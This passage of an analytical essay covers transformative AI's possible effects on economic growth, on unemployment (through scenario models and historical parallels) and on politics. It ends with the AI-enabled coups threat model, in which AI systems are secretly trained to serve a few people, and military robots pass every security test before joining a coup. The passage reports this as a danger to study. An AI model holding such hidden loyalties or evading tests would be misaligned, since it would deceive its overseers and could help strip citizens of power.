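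The growth rates in dispute are small next to any of the thresholds. Economic Innovation Group's *Understanding AI and Productivity* considers a lasting rise in productivity growth from 1.5% to 2.2% a year. That would make GDP per head 7% higher after a decade than otherwise, which is substantial but "hardly unprecedented", given the boom of 1995–2004. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here* describes Brynjolfsson's bet with the economist Robert Gordon that American productivity growth will average more than 1.8% a year from 2020 to 2029. Brynjolfsson could win comfortably without AI being transformative by his own definition. Three times the recent average of 1.4% would be 4.2% a year, and that is still growth in labour productivity, which firms can raise just by buying more equipment for each worker.

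## How AI could raise growth that far, and what could hold it back

To raise growth from about 3% a year to 20% or 30%, AI would have to remove whatever limits growth today, which in most economists' models is the supply of people. A country can save more and build more machines, but extra machines are of little use without more people to run them. AI could get round this limit by producing goods and services itself, so that firms could buy labour as they buy equipment. It could also take over research, so that new ideas arrive faster and the income from them funds more research.

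### Labour that firms can build

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023; last revised September 2025) defines transformative AI by its effect on production, as AI that makes machines such good substitutes for workers that building more machines is enough to drive growth. Today, machines and workers mostly complement each other. A second excavator is little use to a firm with one driver, but if excavators drove themselves, the firm could keep adding them.

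In the extreme case, machines can do all work, including making more machines. Their number then grows at this rate:

growth of machines = s × A − d

Here s is the share of output that people reinvest, A is how many machines one machine could build in a year if it did nothing else, and d is the share of machines that wear out each year. Suppose people reinvest 20% of output and 5% of machines wear out. If a machine can build one copy of itself a year, the number of machines grows by 15% a year. Growth of 30% requires machines that can copy themselves in about seven months. None of this depends on new inventions. If inventors also keep raising A, growth gets faster every year.

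Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu made a similar calculation for AI workers in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. Assuming no technological progress, they found that growth would exceed 30% a year if people saved a fifth of output and an AI that did an average American's work cost no more than about $15,000. They estimated that it would cost about that much, based on the price of computer chips and a rough guess at how much computing a human brain does. The estimate only holds if AI software becomes about as efficient as the brain, and it leaves out the cost of a robot body.

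A common objection is that natural resources would run short. Trammell and Korinek reply that scarce resources would hold growth back much less than scarce labour does. In a simple version of their model, long-run growth depends on how much of the economy's income goes to things nobody can make more of:

growth of output = growth of technology ÷ share of income going to inputs in fixed supply

Workers receive about two thirds of income, and their supply is fixed if the population is constant. Technology that improves by 1% a year then raises output by 1.5% a year. If machines replace workers, only natural resources remain in fixed supply, and they receive less than 5% of income. With a 5% share, the same technological progress raises output by 20% a year.

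The result depends on natural resources' share of income staying small. If resources became a serious bottleneck, their prices and their share of income would rise and growth would slow. Trammell and Korinek think this could happen eventually, but not soon. People use energy less than one five-thousandth as fast as sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface.

### Research that pays for more research

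Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy starts from Kremer's feedback loop, in which more people produce more ideas and those ideas let the economy support more people. The loop broke down around 1880, when richer societies began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, since a richer economy can pay for more AI systems that do research even if people don't have more children. But ideas get harder to find as technology advances, which could hold growth back.

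Whether the repaired loop speeds up or fades depends on two numbers. The first, r, is the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research effort rises by 1%. The second, α, is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%.

Suppose machines do all the research and technology improves by 1%. Output rises by 1% at once. People invest part of the extra output in new capital, which raises output by a further α%, and so on, until output is up by 1 ÷ (1 − α)%. If spending on research rises in step, technology improves again, by this much:

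strength of the loop = r ÷ (1 − α)

If the result is above 1, each round of progress brings a larger one and growth accelerates. If it is below 1, each round is smaller than the last and growth fades, unless a rising population keeps it going. Growth stays constant only if the result is exactly 1. Davidson found that most theories of growth need a coincidence like this to explain a steady rate, which is one reason he didn't assume that income per head would keep growing by 2% a year.

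The best-known estimate of r for the whole economy, by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, is about a third. If production still relies on workers and α is also about a third, the strength of the loop is 0.5, so automating research alone would not lead to explosive growth. Automating production too could make the loop far stronger. α could rise to 0.95, with natural resources making up the rest, which would raise the strength to nearly 7.

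Trammell and Korinek give several reasons why r might be higher for AI. As more people have gone into research, the average researcher may have become less able. Correcting for this raises r to about 0.6, and AI developers could avoid the problem by copying their best system. Estimates of r are also much higher in computing, at above 1 for AI software and about 5 for computer chips, although the chip figure assumes that the industry gained nothing from advances elsewhere.

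Even a loop that eventually fades could start with a surge. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity had been doubling about every ten months.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models how progress in one field of research helps others. In its simulation, AI takes over all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors. Within six years the model reaches a singularity, where output becomes infinite. A real economy would run into some limit that the model leaves out, but the result suggests that the feedback between research fields might need little automation outside software to produce explosive growth.

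*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) finds almost the opposite for the years up to 2030. In its model, faster research adds less than 1% to labour productivity by then, even if AI improves extremely quickly, because research also involves physical tasks that AI doesn't speed up. Anton Korinek worked on both papers, so the difference comes from the models and not from rival schools of thought. The second model covers only a few years and omits some of the feedback between research and automation, and the paper says the model probably understates the effect.

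Other things could also hold research back. Some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, so a million researchers may finish little sooner than a thousand. AI may also need to learn from what happens in real factories and hospitals, and that information grows only as fast as the economy does. Profits could be another limit, because a company that invents a better product earns extra money only until a rival improves on it. If inventions came too quickly, few would repay their cost. Ben Jones, whose work Agrawal and colleagues summarise, adds that regulatory approval and persuading people to use new products take time. He concludes that AI able to help with many parts of research matters more than AI that is brilliant at a few.

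### The tasks that AI cannot do

Ben Jones's conclusion also applies to the economy as a whole. A hospital with perfect diagnoses still needs someone to perform surgery. Economists call such tasks weak links, because the task in shortest supply limits what the others can achieve. Philippe Aghion and two co-authors had earlier used this idea to show how growth could stay modest even after AI had taken over nearly all tasks.

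The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Below 1, every task is essential. Take an economy with just two tasks and an elasticity of 0.5. If the tasks produce amounts x and y, total output is:

output = 2 ÷ (1/x + 1/y)

At first, half the workers do each task, x and y are both 1, and output is 1. Then AI learns to do the first task in unlimited amounts at no cost. The term 1/x falls to zero and output doubles to 2. The workers who used to do that task can move to the second, which doubles y and raises output to 4. Further improvements in the AI don't raise output any more, because it then depends only on how much the workers produce.

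The same reasoning works for any number of equally important tasks. If workers originally did all of them and AI takes over a share b, output rises at most to:

(1 − b)^(−2) times its old level

For half of all tasks, that is (1 − 0.5)^(−2), or 4. What this means for the growth rate depends on how long the change takes:

| Share of tasks AI takes over | Largest possible rise in output | Yearly growth if it takes 5 years | If it takes 10 years | If it takes 20 years |
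|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.8 times | 12% | 6% | 3% |
| 50% | 4 times | 32% | 15% | 7% |
| 75% | 16 times | 74% | 32% | 15% |
| 90% | 100 times | 151% | 58% | 26% |

An AI that could do half of all tasks would raise growth just past Davidson's 30% threshold if firms fully adopted it within five years. If adoption took twenty years, people would end up just as rich, but growth would not reach any of the thresholds based on output. In both cases, the boost would end once workers had moved to the remaining tasks, unless AI then learned more of them. Erdil and Besiroglu count such a burst of automation as one of their three arguments for explosive growth, separate from the feedback loops in production and research.

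The elasticity matters as much as the speed. At an elasticity of 0.3, automating half of all tasks raises output at most 2.7 times, or 22% a year over five years. At 0.75, the maximum is 16 times. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, which goes back to an estimate for three broad groups of occupations, and note that other estimates fall on both sides of 1. Above 1, no single task is essential and the argument about weak links fails. Nobody has measured the elasticity for an economy in which AI does most of the work.

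Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 and show that even perfect automation of one field can add little to GDP. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy. If AI did all of that work with infinite productivity, and workers elsewhere stayed where they were, GDP would rise by less than 2%. Doing the same for all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise GDP by about 18%. With an elasticity of 0.75, automating all cognitive work would more than triple GDP.

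Jones and Tonetti then simulated how automation might continue. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth rises only to 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and output becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people. If people must always do even 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year.

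These simulations rest on uncertain history. To estimate how quickly machines took over work in the past, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate when machines began doing them, a measurement they call "heroic". They calculate that, across American business, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

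*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces most of the disagreement about growth to weak links, which economists take much more seriously than AI researchers do. But growth could still be explosive if AI removes the weak links quickly enough. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, mainly because its author expects automation sooner than Jones and Tonetti do. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads fast enough.

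Weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its dangers forward, as Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Most of them have to go before growth speeds up, so an AI that is superhuman only at software could not transform production. A criminal could still use it to break into the financial system, and damage to one link can be very costly for the whole chain.

### Two attempts to weigh it all

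Erdil and Besiroglu weighed their three arguments against nine objections, including regulation, scarce land and energy, and people's preference for things made by other people. They found many of these weak because the people who raise them rarely say how much slower growth would be. For example, resources will limit growth at some point, but that does not show that the limit is below 30% a year. They also thought the preference for human-made goods mattered less if AI can replace people across a wide range of work. Regulation could stop explosive growth, but governments around the world would probably have to maintain it together for a long time, while the rewards for abandoning it grew and AI became cheaper to train.

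Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century is about even. By their account, Davidson had put the chance of explosive growth at 30% even if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. Both figures are judgements, because the models show what follows from an assumption but not how likely the assumption is. Erdil and Besiroglu warn against confidence in their own estimate, because it relies on applying theories of growth far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

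*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a RAND report (Sytsma 2025), compared two scenarios for 2025 to 2045. In one, AI only helps human workers and researchers. In the other, AI agents can replace them completely, and firms can create more agents by buying more computing power. Across many simulations with different assumptions, the economy with AI agents grew an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster. The median difference was 2.6 points, so a minority of very fast runs pulled the average up. In about 2% of runs, the economy with assistive AI grew faster, because the agents were inefficient and short of computing power.

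By 2045 the economy was on average about 3.6 times as large with agents as without them. A steady lead of 3.8 percentage points in annual growth would make it only about twice as large, so the average again probably reflects the extreme runs, in some of which the economy was thousands of times larger or more.

Sytsma finds that an economy with AI agents grows by only about 4–6% a year on average, far below Cotra's 20–30%, even assuming that agents are perfect substitutes for workers, that each is one to ten times as productive as a person, and that nobody has trouble controlling them. The main constraint is the number of agents, so the most important assumptions are how much society invests in computing and how many agents a given amount of computing can run. Sytsma varies the second a thousandfold. Agents add more than 15 percentage points to annual growth by 2045 only when they make up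 more than 90% of researchers, and they make little difference at 10–50%.

### Where the low estimates come from

The economist Daron Acemoglu expects far less. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated the effect of AI on American productivity over ten years with a short calculation:

gain in productivity = share of tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu used estimates from other studies that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, and that firms would find it worthwhile to use it for about 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Early experiments suggested that AI cut the labour cost of such tasks by about 27%, which is roughly 14.4% of their total cost. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a gain of about 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

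The gap between this figure and explosive growth comes mostly from the share of tasks AI does. If AI did Acemoglu's 4.6% of tasks for free, instead of at a modest saving, output would rise by at most 10% in ten years under the formula for weak links, or about 1% a year. If AI did half of all tasks for free over the same period, output would grow by 15% a year.

Acemoglu's calculation also leaves out the feedback loops. It does not include AI workers producing the means to build more AI workers, and Trammell and Korinek note that estimates of this kind tend to ignore research. These omissions are reasonable for the AI tools Acemoglu had in mind. In Sytsma's model, assistive AI adds only about 0.2 percentage points to annual growth, which is close to Acemoglu's forecast.

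The inputs are also open to dispute. Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and got a gain of 0.7 points a year, at least seven times his estimate. The experiments he relied on tested early language models, and AI has improved greatly since. Trammell and Korinek cite a finding by the testing organisation METR that the length of the tasks AI systems can handle had been doubling about every seven months. The share of tasks AI could do is therefore probably much larger than Acemoglu assumed, although the share firms will hand over within ten years is harder to judge.

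Korinek and colleagues show that one set of equations can produce both kinds of forecast. In their modest scenario, GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI, slightly more than Acemoglu's estimate implies. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. GDP is then 32% higher than without AI and grows by 15% a year. They vary how many tasks AI can do, how widely people use it and how much it improves each task, but keep the elasticity at 0.5. Even the extreme scenario falls short of Cotra's threshold, but it covers only the next few years and assumes no rapid progress in robotics.

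## Mass unemployment

In the extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues describe, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, but only 18% of cognitive workers are unemployed in their model. Forecasts of mass unemployment often fail to distinguish between AI being able to do most jobs, AI actually doing them, and people being left without work, though each can happen without the next.

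### From ability to unemployment

An AI that can do a job replaces the worker only if it costs less, including the cost of checking its output and reorganising work around it, and if customers and the law accept it. Karnofsky's jobs test, which can cover work that earns more than half of the world's wages, accounts for the cost of running the AI but not for these other obstacles.

The cost of automation alone could delay mass unemployment for a long time. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, cite a 2024 study's estimate for tasks that computer vision systems could already do. Employing people would still make economic sense for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. General-purpose AI agents may spread faster, because a firm doesn't have to build a new system for each task.

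When AI takes over some work, whether people end up unemployed depends partly on how employers respond and whether new tasks appear. If AI does half the work of an accounting firm, the firm could dismiss half its staff, or cut its prices and take on more clients. New tasks might include auditing the AI. Korinek and colleagues cite an estimate that new tasks for people roughly offset automation between 1947 and 1987, but offset only about half of it between 1987 and 2017.

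Accountants the firm no longer needs can look for other work, though this takes time and they may lack the right skills. If accountants accept lower pay, the firm may keep more of them. AI could therefore do most of today's work and leave few people unemployed, but make many people poorer.

### A model of the years to 2030

Korinek and colleagues published their model in September 2026 through the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. They built it to show what different assumptions about AI imply, and did not assign probabilities to the results.

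The model divides American workers into two groups. The first is the 62% who work in cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs. The second is everyone else, from electricians to cooks. In the model, AI affects only the first group.

Each scenario sets separate values for what AI can do and what people use it for. In the extreme scenario, AI can do or assist with half of all work in the economy, and people use it for 60% of that, so AI is involved in 30% of all work. It replaces the worker in 90% of those cases and helps in the rest, and no new tasks appear.

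Unemployment then develops month by month. AI reduces the number of cognitive workers that firms want at current pay. Pay falls in response, but each year it closes only half the gap to the level at which firms would employ everyone. In the meantime, firms cut staff, first by not replacing people who leave and then by laying others off.

Meanwhile, the economy is getting richer, which raises demand for the other group of workers. Laid-off cognitive workers can apply for those jobs, but a software engineer can't quickly become an electrician. In the model, a job search outside a worker's own group is normally 17% as effective as one inside it. The extreme scenario lowers this to 4%, because so many people would be looking at once for jobs that don't exist yet. Unemployment rises by the number of workers cognitive occupations shed minus the number other occupations hire.

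| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work that AI can do or assist with | – | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work for which people use AI | – | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for every 100 automated | – | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Growth of GDP | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
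| Labour share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive pay, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in other occupations, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Cognitive jobs, change since mid-2026 | – | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

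In the extreme scenario, for every 100 people in the labour force, cognitive occupations lose about 13 jobs, other occupations gain about 5, and the number of unemployed rises by about 8. Unemployment would reach 11.9%, above the yearly peak of just under 10% that followed the 2008 financial crisis. In the modest scenario, unemployment rises by only a tenth of a percentage point.

In the extreme scenario, workers as a whole earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, because their share of income falls by a quarter while GDP is a third higher. Owners of capital receive the entire gain. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore the income of cognitive workers and still leave everyone else more than 20% better off.

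Compensating workers is harder to afford if AI replaces many people but is only slightly better at the work. In one variant, AI is as capable as in the substantial scenario but as disruptive as in the extreme one, and new capital arrives slowly. GDP is then 7.2% higher than without AI, and compensating cognitive workers would take 84% of the gain.

The extreme scenario assumes both more capable AI and much worse prospects for workers who have to change occupation, so its unemployment figure depends on both. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can estimate those prospects precisely, because AI has not yet displaced many workers.

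The paper also lists several things its model leaves out. In a recession, laid-off workers cut their spending, which causes further layoffs, but the model doesn't include this effect. In the model, a former manager who becomes a plumber also immediately earns as much as any other plumber. Both omissions probably make the results too mild.

The model's most important limit is its assumption that AI takes over no physical work. Other occupations can therefore always expand, and displaced workers eventually find jobs in them. The model can produce years of high unemployment but not a permanent lack of work. With capable robots, displaced workers could no longer count on finding those jobs, which is largely why the simulation stops in 2030.

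### What Americans expect

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. They asked separately about AI's abilities, its use and job loss, and told people to say what AI would be able to do regardless of whether anyone would use it.

The median respondent expected AI to match a skilled professional by 2030 at six of eight tasks, which ranged from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. But the median respondent expected people to use AI for only about 40% of what it could do. The median respondent also thought a worker who lost a job to AI would need about eight months to find one in a new occupation, compared with about three months for an ordinary job search. Opinions varied widely. While 39% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, 40% said it never would be.

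When Korinek and colleagues ran the survey answers through their model, the typical result was close to the substantial scenario, with unemployment of 4.6%. The survey never asked people to forecast unemployment, so this is not a public forecast. Only 3,259 people answered all the required questions, and the researchers supplied the remaining assumptions.

People also seemed to think their own jobs were safer than others. Based on the list of tasks, the median cognitive worker expected AI to be able to do about 71% of cognitive work by 2030, but when asked about their own working hours, the same group put the figure at 27%.

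### Lower pay instead of lost jobs

Even with the same AI, how many people lose their jobs depends heavily on how quickly pay falls. In the extreme scenario, if pay adjusted immediately, only 2.6% of cognitive workers would be unemployed, but cognitive workers would earn 42% less than without AI. If pay took seven years to close half the gap, those who kept their jobs would earn slightly more than without AI, but 24% of cognitive workers would be unemployed.

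Britain's hand-loom weavers were closer to the first case. Many kept working as their wages collapsed, so much of the damage would not have shown up in an unemployment rate.

Robert Allen called the wider lag of British wages behind output "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels. By Allen's estimates, output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Profits grew as a share of income.

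Historians dispute the size of the gap, partly because it depends on what workers paid for food, rent and clothing. Allen relied on a wage index by the economic historian Charles Feinstein. Gregory Clark, another economic historian, used different prices and found that real wages rose considerably faster, though Allen has defended the more pessimistic figures. Machines may not explain the whole pause, since the population was also growing quickly and the wars with France disrupted trade until 1815. But the dispute is about average wages, and a faster rise in those would not have helped the weavers.

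Wages did eventually rise with output. Anton Korinek's explanation, in a 2024 summary of his research, is that labour replaced land as the scarce resource during industrialisation. Once people could keep building machines and factories, the labour to run them was scarce, which pushed wages up. Living standards in advanced economies have risen about twentyfold since.

AI and robots could reverse this by making labour something firms can build, too. Korinek and the economist Donghyun Suh simulated economies in which transformative AI arrives in 5 or 20 years. Output grows more than tenfold, but wages collapse. If that is right, the recovery after Engels' pause is poor evidence that wages would recover after a similar pause caused by AI.

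### Everyone works, but for a vanishing share

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo shows that workers' share of income could fall towards zero without any unemployment. He assumes that AI can do every kind of work if it has enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit.

Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, perhaps including live performance and hospitality, doesn't have to. AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, while people may keep some of the supplementary work to themselves.

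In neither kind of work can pay rise indefinitely. If the computing power needed to do a person's job costs $20 an hour, no employer will pay that person more than $20. Workers still earn something, because computing power is scarce and each worker saves some of it. But their total pay levels off while the economy keeps growing:

labour share of income ≤ H ÷ (H + Q)

Here H is the computing power needed to replicate all human work, and Q is machines' computing power. If Q equals H, workers receive at most half of all income. If Q is 99 times H, they receive at most 1%, even if they all have jobs.

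That point may be far off. Restrepo puts the capacity of all the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations per second, and that of a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Even at the lower figure, eight billion brains have about 80,000 times the capacity of all computers. If the world's computing power doubled every ten months, as the capacity of Nvidia's chips has recently, the gap would close in about 14 years. Thompson and colleagues doubt that rapid growth will last, because chips are approaching physical limits and further gains will cost more.

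Restrepo argues that workers as a group would still earn at least as much as before AI. They could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so in a competitive economy they would not accept less. He concedes that the argument fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for other scarce resources. The zone would still need land and energy, and the AI economy might outbid it for both.

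Thompson and colleagues consider the benefit to workers "much less assured". Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no automation, so the comparison does not show whether workers would be better off than they are today, when automation is partial. Thompson and colleagues add that wages have historically fallen when machines took over the parts of a job that required the most expertise. Workers also might not receive the full value of what they produce if the owners of AI gained overwhelming political power.

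The effect on workers also depends on what limits automation on the way to Restrepo's end point. If the main limit is computing power, AI takes over work gradually and workers have time to move to other work. If it is knowing how to automate a task, each breakthrough can cause a sudden loss. People with a rare skill might earn a large premium for years, then suddenly lose it when AI can do the last task that only they could do.

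### Who could find other work

Some workers would find it easier to move to new jobs than others. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) scored 356 occupations, covering about 96% of American workers, on how well their workers could cope with losing their jobs. The score gives equal weight to workers' savings, how well their skills transfer to other occupations, the density of their local job market, and their age, since older workers tend to have more trouble finding new work.

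They then compared the scores with a measure of how many of each occupation's tasks language models could help with. The two tend to rise together. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average ability to adapt, such as marketing managers and web developers.

The worrying group is the 6.1 million people, or 4.2% of workers, whose occupations are in both the most exposed quarter and the quarter least able to adapt. An earlier version of the study, which Agrawal and colleagues cite, put the number at 7.2 million. Most of these workers are office clerks or secretaries. Their share of the workforce is highest in college towns and state capitals, where universities and governments employ many administrative staff.

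Manning and Aguirre stress that they are not predicting who will lose a job. Their score relies on evidence from past layoffs, when most of the economy was operating normally. A web developer's skills transfer well to other computer jobs, but that helps little if AI takes over those jobs too.

Data that Korinek and colleagues use suggest that the ranking could reverse if AI affected all cognitive work at once. Unemployed sales and office workers who find a job take one outside the cognitive occupations 28% of the time, compared with 10% for managers and professionals. Clerks have less money to live on while they search, but they may be more ready to take the jobs that remain.

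### Jobs in late 2026

So far, AI has had little visible effect on total employment. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could do or assist with about 14% of the work in the American economy, and that people used it for about a tenth of that, or 1.4% of all work. Their three scenarios start from the same point and diverge mostly after 2027, so the small effect so far is consistent with all of them.

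Early effects may also not appear in the unemployment rate. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, reported in November that AI may be slowing hiring in the United States without raising unemployment. In the model, about 0.6% of cognitive workers normally leave their jobs each month, so firms could cut these jobs by around 7% a year by not replacing people who leave, without laying anyone off.

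Slower hiring would hurt people starting their careers most. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen that used records from the payroll company ADP. They found that in occupations highly exposed to AI, employment fell more for young workers, but not in less exposed occupations. This is consistent with AI replacing beginners, but it doesn't rule out other causes that affect the same occupations, such as a slump in technology hiring.

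Call centres are an obvious place to look for job losses, because chatbots answer routine questions well. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reports that worldwide call centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment was lower than a year earlier in only the latest eight of the company's 70 quarterly readings since 2009.

Other reports suggest the opposite. Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* describes rapid growth in overseas call centres and quotes Torsten Slok as saying AI is "fueling" the industry's expansion. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) finds that outsourcing in the Philippines, which employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, is still growing.

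These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the Philippine figure includes other outsourced work as well as call centres, and employment can grow in one country while the world total falls. A decline of 5.3% in almost three years is also far smaller than the collapse many people predicted. But the article's author sees a shortage of entry-level opportunities as the main challenge even in the Philippines.

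## Political power and political conflict

If AI put more than a tenth of the workforce out of work, politicians could hardly ignore it. But a prediction that AI will "dominate politics" could mean either that AI becomes the main issue in elections and government, as the conflict between workers and employers once was, or that a few people using AI, or AI systems themselves, rule over everyone else. Either could happen without the other. AI might be the main issue in a healthy democracy, and a small group might use AI to seize a country whose voters cared mostly about food prices.

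### Politics after the first factories

Machines caused political unrest long before they changed the political system. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines between 1811 and 1816, and in 1812 Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death. Britain had no factory law with inspectors to enforce it until 1833, about seventy years after the invention of the spinning jenny. Many working men in towns gained the vote in 1867, trade unions gained secure legal status in 1871, and nearly all men could vote by 1918. Marx and Engels published the *Communist Manifesto* in 1848, but the Labour Party did not form a government until 1924.

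In a 1967 essay, the political scientists Seymour Martin Lipset and Stein Rokkan traced Europe's parties to four old divisions. They attributed two of these to the Industrial Revolution: landowners against industrialists, and workers against employers. They thought party systems in the 1960s still largely followed the divisions of the 1920s. An issue that dominates politics in this sense shapes which parties exist and who votes for them, not just what people worry about.

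In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that Europe's ruling elites gave workers the vote because they feared revolution. Elites could promise to share their wealth, but workers had little reason to trust a promise that elites could break once the unrest ended. Giving workers the vote made the promise much harder to break. Other scholars put more weight on parties competing for new supporters.

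Factories also brought workers together in towns, where they could organise and go on strike. A strike only works if the employer needs the strikers, and AI, unlike the factories, might remove that need.

### Is AI the leading issue yet?

By late 2026 AI had become a political issue in the United States. In a September poll by the research centre AP-NORC, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The share saying too fast was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. About eight in ten adults wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and a similar share wanted the same for protecting workers.

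Politicians had begun to respond. On 29 September, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the law firm Arnold & Porter describes in *What's In A Name?*. By 4 December, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law. Three proposals are modest evidence that AI dominates politics, since members introduce more than ten thousand bills in a typical two-year Congress.

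The AP-NORC poll has a similar limit because it asked about AI by itself, so respondents didn't have to say whether AI mattered more than rent or hospital bills. When surveys before the November midterm elections had people compare issues, AI ranked much lower. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) gives results from another AP-NORC poll and from a Gallup survey of registered voters. Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) also lists the Gallup survey's leading issues. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) reports senior congressional staff's guesses about what voters would care about most.

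| Question | Leading answers | AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which issues are among the most important to your vote? (October) | Economy 85%, cost of living 84%, healthcare 69%, Iran war 64% | 35% | EconoTimes |
| Which issues are extremely important to your vote? (October) | The economy, healthcare and the Iran war, the last at 47% | 30%, for building data centres | Saad; EconoTimes |
| Which three issues will matter most to voters? (congressional staff, April) | Cost of living 93%, economy 74% | 6%, including data centres | Punchbowl News |

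Even the 35% probably overstates how much AI mattered to voters, because people could choose several issues. On election day, about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). That left roughly three in ten for all other issues.

AI has also not divided the parties as industry once did. In Labow's poll, 23% of adults said the Democrats would handle AI better, 21% said the Republicans would, and 39% said they could trust neither. In a Pew Research Center survey, 51% agreed with neither party on AI policy.

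The data centres that run AI are the closest to an exception. They were a major factor for more than half of midterm voters, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), and large majorities opposed having one built in their community. Most opponents backed Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed a local data centre but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates, so for them, at least, the issue did not outweigh party loyalty.

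These surveys could understate AI's importance, because voters may describe its effects as other issues. A Minnesota truck driver told Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, that his main worry about AI was losing jobs, including his own, to self-driving trucks. If that happened, he might tell a pollster that his biggest concern was the economy, just as a weaver in the 1840s might have named wages or the price of bread. The figures for data centres could instead overstate AI's importance, because people may object to a data centre's noise or its effect on electricity bills without having any view on whether AI will transform society.

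The evidence would be stronger if AI led polls on the country's most important issue for several years and voters or whole parties changed sides because of it. Neither had happened by late 2026, but that is little evidence of what will happen in the 2030s or 2040s. In the early 1790s, about thirty years into the Industrial Revolution, British politicians were arguing far more about the revolution in France than about factories.

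### Rulers who need fewer people

The fear that AI will let someone dominate politics starts from the fact that rulers have always needed other people's help. Soldiers and officials have to carry out orders, and workers have to keep the economy running and produce something to tax. Any of these groups can refuse. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to take over the Soviet government. An elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, which an army of obedient machines would have done, and the coup collapsed within three days.

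Tom Davidson, who had earlier studied explosive growth, examined this danger with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar in *AI-Enabled Coups*, published in 2025. They argue that a very small group, or even one person, could use sufficiently advanced AI to seize power, including in an established democracy. They describe three ways in which AI raises the risk:

- Open loyalty to a leader: a president or general replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems built to obey that person and not the law.
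- Secret loyalty: someone at an AI company trains systems to serve them while appearing to serve everyone. Military robots might pass every security test and then take part in a coup.
- Exclusive access: a few people control AI that is far better than any human at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons, and use it to gain power until nobody can stop them.

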